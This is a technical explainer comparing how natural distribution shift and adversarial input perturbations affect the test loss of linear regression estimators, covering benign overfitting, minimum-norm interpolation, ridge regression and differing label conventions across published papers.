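# Natural distribution shift and adversarial perturbation: what each does to the test loss of a learned linear estimator

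## What is fitted, and how does each kind of change enter its test loss?

Linear regression predicts a number by taking a weighted sum of measured features. A fitting procedure chooses the weights using training examples, each paired with its correct answer, called the label. The test loss is the average squared error on examples not used in the fitting. Standard theory assumes that these examples come from the same source as the training examples.

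The assumption can fail through a natural distribution shift, in which the source of the inputs changes but the relation between features and label stays the same. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of a model that predicts men's weight from their height, trained in one country and used in another where men are taller. The assumption can also fail through an adversarial perturbation, in which someone changes each input slightly, within a set limit, in whichever way makes the prediction most wrong. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, trace the observation of this failure to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues on linear classifiers and a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues on deep networks.

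The two 2024 papers share authors and much of their set-up but reach contrasting conclusions. Both study benign overfitting, in which an estimator fits noisy training labels exactly and still predicts well on fresh samples. Hao and Zhang prove that the adversarial loss of such an estimator grows without bound as the training set grows. Hao and colleagues find that the loss under a natural shift settles at a constant level and falls as the model gets more parameters. Part of this contrast comes from a real difference between adversarial and natural changes, and part comes from how the papers define the two losses, which short algebra can separate.

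### A model with two features

Suppose two features both have mean zero. The first has variance 1, and the second has variance 0.0001, so its standard deviation is only 0.01. The label equals the first feature plus noise of variance 1, so the true weights are (1, 0). An analyst fits both weights by least squares to 1,000 examples.

The standard error of a weight is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of (number of examples × variance of the feature). It is about 0.03 for the first weight and about 3.2 for the second. A feature that barely varies provides little information about its weight, so label noise can move the fitted weight far from its true value. Suppose the fitted weights are (1, 3).

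This mistake is almost invisible on fresh samples. The prediction is off by three times the second feature, so typically by 0.03, and the mean square of this error is 0.0009, compared with a noise variance of 1. But if someone perturbs the second feature by 0.1, the prediction moves by 0.3 and the squared error rises to about 0.09, a hundred times as much. That perturbation is a tenth of the length of a typical input and ten standard deviations of the second feature.

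Random displacements of the same average size can raise the test loss a lot or hardly at all. If a mean squared length of 0.01 is divided between the two features in proportion to their variances, the extra loss from the wrong weight rises from 0.0009 to 0.00091. If it is divided equally, the extra loss rises to 0.046. The increase depends on how much of the displacement falls on features whose fitted weights are wrong, and the weights tend to be most wrong for features that varied little in the training data.

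### Covariance and its directions

In general there are p features, collected in a vector x with mean zero, and the label is y = x'θ + ε. The vector θ holds the true weights, the prime marks a transpose (so x'θ is the weighted sum of the features), and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of x. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of xx'. Nearly every derivation below uses the fact that, for any fixed weight vector v, v'Σv is the mean of (x'v)².

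Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the data's components along them are uncorrelated. The variance along the j-th eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ_j, and the eigenvalues are usually sorted from largest to smallest. In the two-feature model, the eigenvectors are the directions of the two features. When features are correlated, the eigenvectors combine them. For example, if two instruments measure nearly the same thing, their sum is a high-variance direction and their difference a low-variance one. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, call the high-variance directions "major" and the low-variance ones "minor". Hao and Zhang call the low-variance ones "tail features".

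The number of low-variance directions alone is a poor guide to how they behave, because a few of them may hold most of their combined variance. Hao and Zhang instead use two effective ranks from earlier work on benign overfitting. Both exclude the first k directions. The rank r_k is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the largest of them, and R_k is the square of that sum divided by the sum of their squares. If 500 directions remain and all have the same variance, both ranks equal 500. If infinitely many remain and each has half the variance of the one before (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), r_k is 2 and R_k is 3. Hao and Zhang end the high-variance group at the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n, the number of training examples.

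### Choosing the weights

Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors on the training examples. If there are fewer features than examples and no feature is a linear combination of the others, exactly one weight vector does this. If there are more features than examples, infinitely many weight vectors typically fit the training labels exactly, including their noise, so choosing one requires a further rule.

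The minimum-norm interpolator is the weight vector with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the training labels exactly. It matters in large part because gradient descent on the unpenalized squared error, started from zero weights, converges to it. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) give this as a reason for studying it in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, and add that stopping gradient descent early has an effect similar to penalizing the weights.

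Ridge regression applies such a penalty openly. It minimises the average squared training error plus κ times the squared length of the weights. With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the labels stacked in a vector y, the solution is

θ̂ = X'(XX' + nκI)⁻¹y,

where I is the identity matrix; letting κ go to zero gives the minimum-norm interpolator. (Tang and colleagues leave out the factor n, so the same number stands for different penalties in different papers.) If the sample covariance matches Σ, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight along direction j by λ_j/(λ_j + κ). With κ = 0.01, the weights (1, 3) of the example become about (0.99, 0.03): the penalty hardly touches the first and almost wipes out the second.

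Principal component regression makes the same distinction with a sharp cutoff. It finds the k directions along which the training inputs vary most, runs least squares on those, and gives every other direction a weight of zero. In the example, k = 1 gives weights of about (1, 0). Both methods do well there because the true weight on the second feature happens to be zero. If that low-variance feature did influence the label, shrinking its weight would discard signal along with noise.

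All of this also applies to models that are linear in fixed transformations of the inputs. Hao and colleagues, for example, multiply x by a random matrix, replace negative values with zero, and fit weights to the result by the minimum-norm rule.

### Excess loss, bias and variance

Write e = θ̂ − θ for the fitted minus the true weights. On a new example the prediction error is y − x'θ̂ = ε − x'e. Squaring and averaging gives σ² + e'Σe, since the new noise is independent of everything else. The true weights themselves incur σ², which no estimator can avoid, so the interesting part is the excess loss

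e'Σe = λ_1e_1² + λ_2e_2² + … ,

with e_j the weight error along direction j. Each squared error counts in proportion to the variance of its direction.

The error vector has two sources. Ridge regression and the minimum-norm rule are both linear in the labels, so θ̂ is the sum of what the method would return for noiseless labels and what it makes of the noise alone. Bias is the excess loss that would remain without noise; variance is the average excess loss that the noise contributes. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, work out both for least squares and the minimum-norm interpolator, and they apply the same split to the length of the fitted weights, which turns out to be the quantity that an adversary exploits. Let Σ̂ be the sample covariance X'X/n, let Σ̂† be its pseudo-inverse (the inverse on the directions that the training inputs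 span, zero elsewhere), and let tr be the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Averaged over the noise,

- the excess loss is (Πθ)'Σ(Πθ) + (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂†Σ);
- the squared length of θ̂ is ‖Φθ‖² + (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂†).

Here Φ projects onto the span of the training inputs and Π onto its orthogonal complement. The first term in each line concerns the signal. The fit keeps the part of θ in the span and loses the rest.

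The noise terms differ by a single factor of Σ. In the classical case of many more examples than features, Σ̂ is close to Σ, so tr(Σ̂†Σ) is about p. Each direction then adds σ²/n to the excess loss whatever its variance, because the small variance along a low-variance direction cancels the large weight error there. The squared length has no such cancellation, so direction j adds σ²/(nλ_j) to it. In the two-feature model, each feature adds 0.001 to the excess loss, but the first adds 0.001 to the squared length and the second adds 10. A test on fresh samples from the same source does not reveal this difference. With more features than examples, the cancellation works differently, and the excess loss can vanish even though the estimator fits all the noise.

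### Covariate shift

Now let the test inputs come from another distribution, while the label still equals x'θ plus independent noise. The derivation of the excess loss goes through unchanged except that the average of (x'e)² now runs over the new inputs. As Tang and colleagues write it, the loss is

e'Σ_T e,

where Σ_T is the average of xx' under the test distribution (T for target). They require only that this average be finite. Since Σ_T is a second moment and not a covariance around the new mean, it includes shifts of the mean: moving every input by the same vector m adds (m'e)² to the loss. The split into bias and variance survives too, with Σ_T in place of Σ, so the noise term of the minimum-norm interpolator becomes (σ²/n) tr(Σ̂†Σ_T).

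Hao and colleagues describe the shift as a displacement: the test input is x + δ, with δ drawn independently of x and of the noise. Then

mean of ((x + δ)'e)² = e'Σe + e'Σ_δ e,

where Σ_δ is the average of δδ'. The cross term disappears because δ is independent of x and has mean zero. When x itself has mean zero, independence suffices, and δ may have a mean of its own. That is just as well for the example of height and weight, which is a shift of the mean, although the authors simplify their proofs by taking δ to have mean zero.

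Displacements are a narrower class than covariate shifts. An independent displacement can only add to e'Σe, so it never lowers the test loss. Other covariate shifts can lower it. In the example, the excess loss of the weights (1, 3) would fall to zero if the second feature stopped varying. For models built on transformed inputs, such as that of Hao and colleagues, the formula e'Σ_T e still holds if Σ_T describes the transformed features. The sum of two terms does not hold, because the displacement passes through the transformation before the weights are applied.

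### The adversary

Give the adversary a budget α, the greatest Euclidean length that a perturbation δ may have, and score the prediction for x + δ against the noiseless label of the original input, x'θ. The error is

(x + δ)'θ̂ − x'θ = x'e + δ'θ̂.

The first part is already there and the adversary controls the second. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality δ'θ̂ lies between −α‖θ̂‖ and α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the Euclidean length of the fitted weights, and it reaches either end when δ points along θ̂ or directly against it. The adversary takes the sign that agrees with x'e. So the worst squared error at x is (|x'e| + α‖θ̂‖)², and the adversarial loss is its average over x:

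mean of (|x'e| + α‖θ̂‖)² = e'Σe + 2α‖θ̂‖ × mean of |x'e| + α²‖θ̂‖².

The paper by Hao and colleagues gives another expression for the perturbation in a linear model, one that does not include a budget. Substituting it into the error gives exactly zero, so this perturbation appears to minimise the loss rather than maximise it.

The last term of the expansion does not depend on the covariance matrix. A large weight on a direction in which the data barely vary adds almost nothing to the loss on fresh samples, but the adversary can exploit the full weight.

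For Gaussian inputs the mean of |x'e| is √(2/π), about 0.8, times the square root of e'Σe, which turns the expansion into a closed formula; Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, state it for any covariance matrix. Without the Gaussian assumption there is a cruder relation that is often enough. Hao and Zhang drop the middle term to get a lower bound, which is legitimate since it is never negative, and use 2ab ≤ a² + b² to get an upper one. After averaging over the training labels, and over random signs of the true weights, as their set-up prescribes,

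α² × mean of ‖θ̂‖² + excess loss ≤ adversarial loss ≤ 2 × (α² × mean of ‖θ̂‖² + excess loss).

Ribeiro and Schön proved the same factor of two in 2022 for a loss that includes the label noise. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed fit, the closed formula lowers the factor to about 1.8. The inequality is useful because it reduces a question about adversaries to one about the length of θ̂. If an estimator's excess loss goes to zero, its adversarial loss grows without bound exactly when α‖θ̂‖ does. With the weights (1, 3), α = 0.1 and Gaussian inputs, the adversarial loss is 0.116, and the lower and upper bounds are 0.101 and 0.202.

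If the budget limits δ in another norm, the dual norm of θ̂ replaces ‖θ̂‖. The dual norm is the largest value of δ'θ̂ over all δ of norm at most 1. For example, if the budget limits the largest change to any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Dohmatob and Scetbon call a budget small only if it becomes negligible relative to the average length of an input as the number of features grows. For Euclidean attacks, that average length is roughly the square root of the sum of all eigenvalues, and the high-variance directions can dominate the sum. A budget that is small by this standard can therefore be far larger than the spread of the data along a low-variance direction.

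The two definitions also differ in the order of their operations. An adversary sees x first and then picks δ, so the maximum stands inside the average:

mean over x of [ maximum over δ of the squared error ].

Hao and colleagues define the loss under natural shift as the worst case over a set of permitted distributions for δ, which puts the maximum outside:

maximum over distributions of δ of [ mean over x and δ of the squared error ].

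Under this definition of natural shift, the test distribution is fixed before any example is drawn. If the permitted displacements and the label are the same in both cases, the adversarial test loss is at least as large as the test loss under natural shift, because an adversary that chooses a displacement for each example can always choose the same one for all of them.

### Which label counts as correct

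The labels, however, are not the same. Hao and colleagues score a displaced input against the label that the true function gives to x + δ. Hao and Zhang score it against the label of the original x. Someone who recomputes the label for the adversary gets the error (x + δ)'e = x'e + δ'e, and the adversarial loss becomes

mean of (|x'e| + α‖e‖)².

If the label moves with an adversarial perturbation, the length of the error vector replaces the length of the fitted weights in the test loss. If the label stays fixed under a natural displacement, θ̂'Σ_δ θ̂ replaces e'Σ_δ e.

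Whether the label is recomputed or held fixed matters most for good estimators. The true weights have e = 0, so no perturbation can increase their loss if the label is recomputed, but their adversarial loss is α²‖θ‖² if the label is held fixed. With a fixed label, a predictor that always outputs zero has loss θ'Σθ for every budget, because the adversary cannot change its output. Holding the label fixed therefore favors weight vectors with small norm, whether or not they are close to the true weights.

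The table compares the least-squares weights (1, 3) with the ridge weights (0.99, 0.03) in the two-feature model with Gaussian inputs. It covers an adversarial perturbation with a budget of 0.1 and a random displacement with the same mean squared length, spread equally over the features.

| Change to the input | Label | What enters the loss | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (0.99, 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
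| None | – | e'Σe | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Random displacement | recomputed | e'Σe + e'Σ_δ e | 0.046 | 0.0001 |
| Random displacement | held fixed | e'Σe + θ̂'Σ_δ θ̂ | 0.051 | 0.0050 |
| Adversary | recomputed | α‖e‖ on top of each absolute error | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
| Adversary | held fixed | α‖θ̂‖ on top of each absolute error | 0.116 | 0.0115 |

The published definitions recompute the label after a random displacement but keep it fixed after an adversarial one. Under these definitions, the adversary appears more than a hundred times as harmful as the random displacement for the ridge weights. When the label is recomputed in both cases, the factor is about one and a half. The convention matters little for the least-squares weights, where the factor is about two and a half under the published definitions and 2.3 when the label is recomputed in both cases.

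The same reasoning limits how much the convention can explain. By the triangle inequality, ‖θ̂‖ and ‖e‖ differ by at most ‖θ‖. Hao and Zhang show that ‖θ̂‖ grows without bound. If ‖θ‖ stays bounded, ‖e‖ also grows without bound, and the adversarial loss diverges under either label. Their main finding therefore doesn't depend on the convention in that case, but comparisons of moderate losses between fairly accurate estimators may depend on it.

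Both conventions are valid. The argument is older in classification, where *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls the recomputed label the "error region" definition and the fixed label the "corrupted instance" definition. It adds a third, "prediction change", which considers only whether the output changes, regardless of the true label. (In linear regression the squared prediction change is at most α²‖θ̂‖², the last term of the expansion above.) The error-region and corrupted-instance definitions coincide if the true label is constant throughout the region that the adversary can reach, as people assume for an imperceptible change to a photograph. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the fixed label because, outside theory, there is usually no label for the perturbed input. The assumption of a constant label fits linear regression poorly, because the true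 label changes, if only slightly, with almost every change to x.

Regression theory still usually keeps the label fixed. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, describe the corresponding loss as widely adopted and list Hao and Zhang, Donhauser and colleagues, and Dohmatob and Scetbon among its users. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (April 2026), which studies wide neural networks, defines adversarial risk the same way.

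Peng and Yang's work also contains an example, well outside linear models, in which the convention changes the rate at which the loss can shrink. They study true functions of smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives the function has). With the label held fixed, the best achievable adversarial loss is of order α² plus the ordinary error whenever β exceeds 1. One step of a proof in the 2026 paper needs a bound on what amounts to the loss with the label recomputed, and in that bound the first term is α to the power 2β. For β = 2 and α = 0.1, the first term is 0.01 with the label fixed and 0.0001 with it recomputed, up to constants. The larger value comes from how much the true function changes within the adversary's reach, which counts as error only if the label is held fixed.

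Papers also differ in whether the adversary knows the noise in the label. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, assume it does not, because neither side has access to a future outcome. Hao and Zhang's definition likewise compares the prediction with x'θ. Ribeiro and Schön, and Dohmatob and Scetbon, compare it with the noisy label y, so ε − x'e replaces x'e and the adversary can push the error in the same direction as the noise. For the true weights of the example, with noise of variance 1 and α = 0.1, the adversarial loss beyond σ² is 0.01 if the adversary does not see the noise and 0.17 if it does. Values from the two groups of papers therefore cannot be compared, even though the formulas look alike.

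### Attacks that leave the label alone

Forbidding any perturbation that would change the true label avoids the choice between fixed and recomputed labels. In a linear model this means δ'θ = 0, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to the true weights. Donhauser and colleagues call such perturbations consistent. The adversary can then use only θ̂_⊥, the part of θ̂ perpendicular to θ, and the loss is the mean of (|x'e| + α‖θ̂_⊥‖)². Since θ̂_⊥ is also the perpendicular part of e, its length exceeds neither ‖θ̂‖ nor ‖e‖, so the loss is no larger than it would be with fixed or recomputed labels.

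For Gaussian inputs with the same variance in every direction, Donhauser and colleagues expand this loss in terms of two errors, the error in the fitted weights' length along θ and ‖θ̂_⊥‖. Ordinary excess loss gives the squares of the two errors equal coefficients. The consistent adversary adds α² to the coefficient of ‖θ̂_⊥‖², along with a cross term that is zero when ‖θ̂_⊥‖ is zero. If an estimator is too short only because every weight is the same fraction of its true value, it has no perpendicular part, and a consistent adversary cannot increase its loss.

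Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, apply the idea to classifiers that predict one of two classes from the sign of x'θ̂. They require that a perturbation leave the true score x'θ unchanged, which is stricter than leaving the true class unchanged. Their error rate is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under class-preserving attacks, and the usual unrestricted error rate is an upper bound. (In regression the label is the score, so the two requirements are the same.) Under a Euclidean budget, a consistent perturbation can flip the prediction at x if and only if α‖θ̂_⊥‖ is at least |x'θ̂|. For an unrestricted perturbation, the condition is the same with ‖θ̂‖ in place of ‖θ̂_⊥‖.

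For Gaussian inputs and labels without noise, the consistent error at budget α therefore equals the unrestricted error at budget ρα, where ρ = ‖θ̂_⊥‖/‖θ̂‖ is the sine of the angle between the fitted and the true weights. Forbidding the adversary to change the label cuts its effective budget by about 5% for the weights (1, 3), where ρ is 0.95, and by about 97% for the ridge weights, where ρ is 0.03.

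Close alignment between the fitted and true weights matters more in high dimension. Vilucchio and colleagues assume inputs with equal variance in every direction, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and fitted weights with a fixed correlation to the true ones. Unless that correlation is perfect, the probability that a consistent attack of fixed budget can flip the prediction at a random input approaches one as the number of features grows. This happens because the classifier's score at a typical input shrinks relative to the length of its weights, while the distance the adversary may move the input stays the same.

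## Why does fitting noise leave a model accurate on new samples but open to attack?

An estimator that fits n noisy labels exactly has absorbed all n noise terms into its weights. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when the minimum-norm interpolator still predicts well, contrary to the usual textbook account. Whether it does depends on where in the weights the noise ends up. The same calculation gives the length of the weight vector, which an adversary exploits.

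### How low-variance directions absorb the noise

Choose a number k and split every input into two parts: its components along the k directions of highest variance, and its components along all the others. Write z for the second, low-variance part, and τ for its total variance, λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + … . The minimum-norm interpolator is θ̂ = X'(XX')⁻¹y, and the matrix XX' splits the same way:

XX' = X_H X_H' + X_L X_L',

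with H for the high-variance components and L for the low-variance ones.

The entry of X_L X_L' in row i and column j is the inner product of z_i and z_j, the low-variance parts of training inputs i and j. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, with mean τ. The off-diagonal entries have mean zero, and *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that their mean square is the sum of the squared eigenvalues beyond the k-th, which equals τ²/R_k by the definition of R_k. A typical off-diagonal entry is therefore smaller than the diagonal entries by a factor of √R_k. With 10,000 low-variance directions of equal variance, it is about 1% of a diagonal entry, so the low-variance parts of different samples are nearly orthogonal.

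Suppose for a moment that they are exactly orthogonal and all have squared length τ. Then X_L X_L' = τI, and the weights on the high-variance directions become

θ̂_H = X_H'(X_H X_H' + τI)⁻¹y.

This is the ridge formula with nκ = τ, so the low-variance features have the same effect as a ridge penalty of size κ, even though the fit includes no explicit penalty. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the theory in these terms, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) finds the same implicit regularization in binary classification.

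The weights on the low-variance directions are just as simple. If u_i is the error that this ridge fit leaves on training example i, then

θ̂_L = (u_1 z_1 + … + u_n z_n)/τ.

The interpolator fits each training example's leftover error u_i by adding a component to θ̂_L along z_i, the low-variance part of that example. On training example i, z_i'θ̂_L equals u_i exactly because the terms from the other examples vanish, so the fit is perfect. On a new sample, every term is an inner product between two nearly orthogonal vectors, so the total contribution to the prediction is close to zero.

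If k is much smaller than n and the high-variance directions carry the signal, the leftover errors are mostly label noise. For a fresh sample, each of the n terms then has mean square σ²/R_k, and since the terms are uncorrelated they add up to nσ²/R_k. The k weights on the high-variance directions add about σ²/n each, as in ordinary least squares. In total, noise adds about

σ²(k/n + n/R_k)

to the excess loss.

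The approximation needs a suitable k. Along a direction of variance λ, the n training examples contribute an eigenvalue of about nλ to XX'. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if nλ_{k+1}, the largest such contribution from the remaining directions, is well below τ, every eigenvalue of X_L X_L' lies within a constant factor of τ. Because r_k = τ/λ_{k+1}, this is the familiar condition r_k ≥ bn for some constant b above 1, and k is again the smallest number that satisfies it.

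For this k, their theorem shows that the noise contribution is within constant factors of σ²(k/n + n/R_k), except that the upper bound has an extra factor that depends on the confidence level. If k is at least a fixed fraction of n, the excess loss stays above a fixed fraction of σ². Benign overfitting requires both k/n and n/R_k to go to zero, so there must be many more low-variance directions than examples. The theorem assumes that the inputs are a linear transformation of independent components with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the mean of the label is linear in x.

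Whether a model that fits noise stays accurate on new samples also depends on the choice of norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the criteria of Bartlett and colleagues for the Euclidean norm, but finds that for other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights, the answer can differ between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

### What happens to the signal

Vanishing noise is not enough, since the built-in penalty also shrinks the true weights. Tsigler and Bartlett analyzed this part in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (2020). As Hao and Zhang restate the result, the signal adds at most a constant multiple of

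κ² × (θ_1²/λ_1 + … + θ_k²/λ_k) + (λ_{k+1}θ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}θ_{k+2}² + …)

to the excess loss. The first bracket is the price of shrinking the high-variance weights. The second is the signal on the low-variance directions, which the interpolator mostly fails to learn.

The small eigenvalues must decay slowly enough to make R_k large, but their sum must be small enough to keep κ = τ/n small. These conditions are hard to meet together for a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions. Bartlett and colleagues show that if λ_j is proportional to j^{−α} ln^{−β}(j+1), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1, where the sum barely converges.

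They regard large but finite dimension as the more typical case. Let the eigenvalues fall exponentially and add the same small variance to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. (With an exponentially small addition, too many of the original directions would count as high-variance, and k would become comparable to n.)

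The linearity assumption is harder to relax. In practice, the squared lengths of the low-variance parts z_i differ between examples. Shamir shows that the interpolator then behaves on the high-variance directions like weighted least squares, with less weight on examples whose z_i is longer. Any such weighting leads to the right answer if the mean label is linear in the high-variance features, but generally not otherwise. In his counterexample, one feature x_1 is uniform on an interval around zero, the label is exp(x_1), and the squared length of z_i is close to the label. The best linear predictor has a positive coefficient on x_1, but the interpolator's coefficient converges to zero. Shamir considers exactly linear relations the exception in practice, so benign overfitting in regression may be rarer than the covariance conditions suggest.

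### What the stored noise does to the length of the weights

The vectors in θ̂_L are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Each is about σ²/τ, and there are n of them, which gives

noise part of ‖θ̂‖² ≈ nσ²/τ = σ²/κ.

The noise part of the squared length is σ² times the trace of (XX')⁻¹, which we can bound from below. The matrix X_H X_H' has rank at most k, so at least n − k of the n eigenvalues of XX' are no larger than the largest eigenvalue of X_L X_L'. That eigenvalue is at most cτ for some constant c. The inverses of those n − k or more eigenvalues therefore sum to at least (n − k)/(cτ), and the noise part is at least σ²(n − k)/(cτ).

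There is a matching upper bound. Mallinar and colleagues bound the variance of the interpolator when the test covariance differs from the training covariance. If the test covariance is the identity matrix, the variance is exactly the noise part of ‖θ̂‖², and their bound becomes a constant multiple of

σ² × [(1/λ_1 + … + 1/λ_k)/n + n/τ].

Because of how k is chosen, each of the first k eigenvalues exceeds τ/(bn), so the first term in the bracket is at most bk/τ. This bound is negligible next to n/τ when k is much smaller than n.

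R_k does not appear in the estimate. Spreading the same total variance over ten times as many low-variance directions makes the stored noise add a tenth as much to the loss on new samples, but does not shorten the weight vector. Suppose n = 1,000, σ² = 1, and 100,000 low-variance directions share a total variance of 10. They add about 0.01 to the excess loss and about 100 to the squared length of the weight vector, so an adversarial budget of 0.1 adds at least 1 to the loss, as much as the label noise does.

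A smaller built-in penalty thus improves accuracy but reduces robustness. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) studies ordinary test loss, but its bounds also show this tradeoff. When the effective ranks are large, its bound on the length of the interpolator is about ‖θ‖ + σ/√κ, and its bound on the test loss, noise included, is about (σ + ‖θ‖√κ)². The product of σ/√κ and ‖θ‖√κ is σ‖θ‖, which does not depend on κ, so changing κ to make one term smaller makes the other larger. An upper bound on the length cannot prove that an attack succeeds, but the eigenvalue argument supplies the lower bound.

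The attack also follows from the formula for θ̂_L. Moving an input a distance α toward the low-variance part of a single training example changes the prediction by about ασ/√τ. Moving it the same distance along θ̂_L, which combines the stored errors of all n examples, changes the prediction by about ασ√(n/τ), or √n times as much. A fresh sample is nearly orthogonal to each of the stored vectors, but an adversary can choose a displacement that is not. Hao and Zhang also attribute the vulnerability to a loss of the orthogonality that Shamir described.

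### The theorem of Hao and Zhang

Their Theorem 1 makes the argument precise for the minimum-norm interpolator. It takes over the assumptions of Bartlett and colleagues on the inputs, gives the noise a constant variance σ² across inputs, and adds random signs for the coordinates of the true weights. With k chosen as above, it requires four quantities to go to zero as n grows:

- k/n;
- n/R_k;
- the signal on the low-variance directions, λ_{k+1}θ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}θ_{k+2}² + …;
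- the shrinkage term, κ² × (θ_1²/λ_1 + … + θ_k²/λ_k).

It also requires the noise variance σ² to exceed κ by a factor that grows without bound. Then, for any budget α > 0, the excess loss goes to zero and the adversarial loss divided by α² goes to infinity, both in probability over the training inputs.

The true weights do not have this problem, because their adversarial loss stays at α²‖θ‖² when the label is held fixed. A robust and accurate linear predictor therefore exists, and the interpolator approaches that predictor's accuracy on new samples.

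The condition on the noise requires that σ²/κ, the estimate for the squared length, diverge. This often follows from the other assumptions. If the largest eigenvalue stays bounded and the signal in the high-variance directions does not vanish, the shrinkage term can tend to zero only if κ does. Any constant amount of label noise then satisfies the condition.

Even noise that vanishes as n grows can be enough to leave the estimator open to attack. In one of Hao and Zhang's examples, λ_j = j^{−(1+1/√n)} and σ² = n^{−1/4}. Here k is of order √n, R_k of order n^{3/2} and κ of order n^{−1/2}. The noise contribution to the excess loss falls like n^{−3/4}, while the squared length grows at least like n^{1/4}. This lower bound diverges slowly, growing only tenfold as n goes from ten thousand to a hundred million. The theorem concerns the limit, and how vulnerable the estimator is at a given n depends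 on σ²/κ.

The underlying bound has the form of a constant times α²σ²/κ, so the adversarial loss diverges even for a shrinking budget, provided that α² shrinks more slowly than κ/σ². The same bound holds after adding an explicit ridge penalty no larger than κ. (Their second theorem concerns larger penalties.)

### Interpolation without noise

If the labels contain no noise, θ̂ is just the projection Φθ of the true weights. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so ‖θ̂‖ is at most ‖θ‖. If the excess loss also goes to zero, the adversarial loss ends up no higher than the α²‖θ‖² of the true weights. Hao and Zhang conclude that overfitting noise, not interpolation itself, causes the explosion.

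They call the noiseless interpolator "always robust", which is true only in the sense that its length stays bounded. This is compatible with the claim by Donhauser and colleagues that interpolation can hurt robustness even without noise, because a projection can change the direction of the weights even though it cannot lengthen them. For Gaussian inputs with equal variance in p directions, the projection keeps on average a fraction f = n/p of the length along θ and adds a perpendicular part of length about √(f(1 − f)) × ‖θ‖. An adversary that must leave the true label unchanged can use this perpendicular part, whose length is never much more than half of ‖θ‖. Noiseless interpolation can therefore raise the adversarial loss moderately but cannot make it diverge.

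### Wide two-layer networks

Hao and Zhang extend the result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is so wide that training barely moves its weights from their random starting values and a first-order expansion around those values describes it well. The model is then linear in its weights, with the network's gradients at the start as features, and gradient descent finds the interpolating weights closest to the starting point. The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow faster than the square of the input dimension p, and p to grow faster than both n and the total input variance l. It also assumes constant label noise and a true function that the linearized network can represent with weights near the starting point. Under conditions on the eigenvalues similar to those of the linear case, the excess loss goes to zero while the adversarial loss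 divided by α² goes to infinity. The one change in mechanism is that the curvature of the activation function adds a ridge penalty, because the kernel matrix after linearization is proportional to XX' plus about 0.68 × l times the identity (and a constant matrix). This penalty changes the lower bound from nα²σ²/τ to nα²σ²τ/l², so the theorem also requires nτ/l² to diverge. The result describes a network that learns no new features during training, which limits how far it applies to networks in ordinary use. Bartlett and colleagues had already called the regime somewhat unrealistic and noted that its features violate the independence assumption of their own theorem.

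### Inputs with equal variance in every direction

Hao and Zhang contrast their result with two earlier studies of linear regression, by Javanmard and colleagues in 2020 and by Donhauser and colleagues. Hao and Zhang say both studies found only a mild adversarial effect, of the size expected for any function with a bounded slope. Those studies let the sample size and the dimension grow together and gave the inputs equal variance in every direction.

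Equal variance rules out the explosion. If Σ is the identity, the excess loss e'Σe from a weight error e equals ‖e‖², so an error of a given size adds the same loss on fresh samples whatever its direction. The length of the fitted weights is at most ‖θ‖ plus the square root of the excess loss, so an estimator that predicts well cannot have very long weights.

The price is that overfitting is no longer benign. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance and twice as many features as examples, the interpolator loses about half of the squared length of θ, and the noise adds about σ² to the excess loss. The squared length of the fitted weights is then about ‖θ‖²/2 + σ². Both losses are moderate, and neither goes to zero or infinity. In terms of the built-in penalty, τ is about as large as the dimension, so κ stays above a constant while n grows. (Close to p = n the weights do become very long, but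 there the loss on fresh samples is just as bad.)

### Classifiers that fit noisy labels

In classification, only the sign of the prediction counts, and the published results appear to contradict each other. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves that any classifier, linear or not, is vulnerable if it fits noisy labels exactly and the data are dense enough. Suppose N balls of radius ρ together hold at least a fraction c_1 of the data. Each ball holds at least c_2/N of the data and contains inputs of only one class. If each training label flips with probability η and the sample size is at least N/(ηc_2) times a logarithmic factor, then with high probability every ball contains a mislabeled training example. A classifier that reproduces all training labels is wrong at those points. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an adversary who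 can move each input by up to 2ρ can cause errors on at least a fraction c_1 of the inputs.

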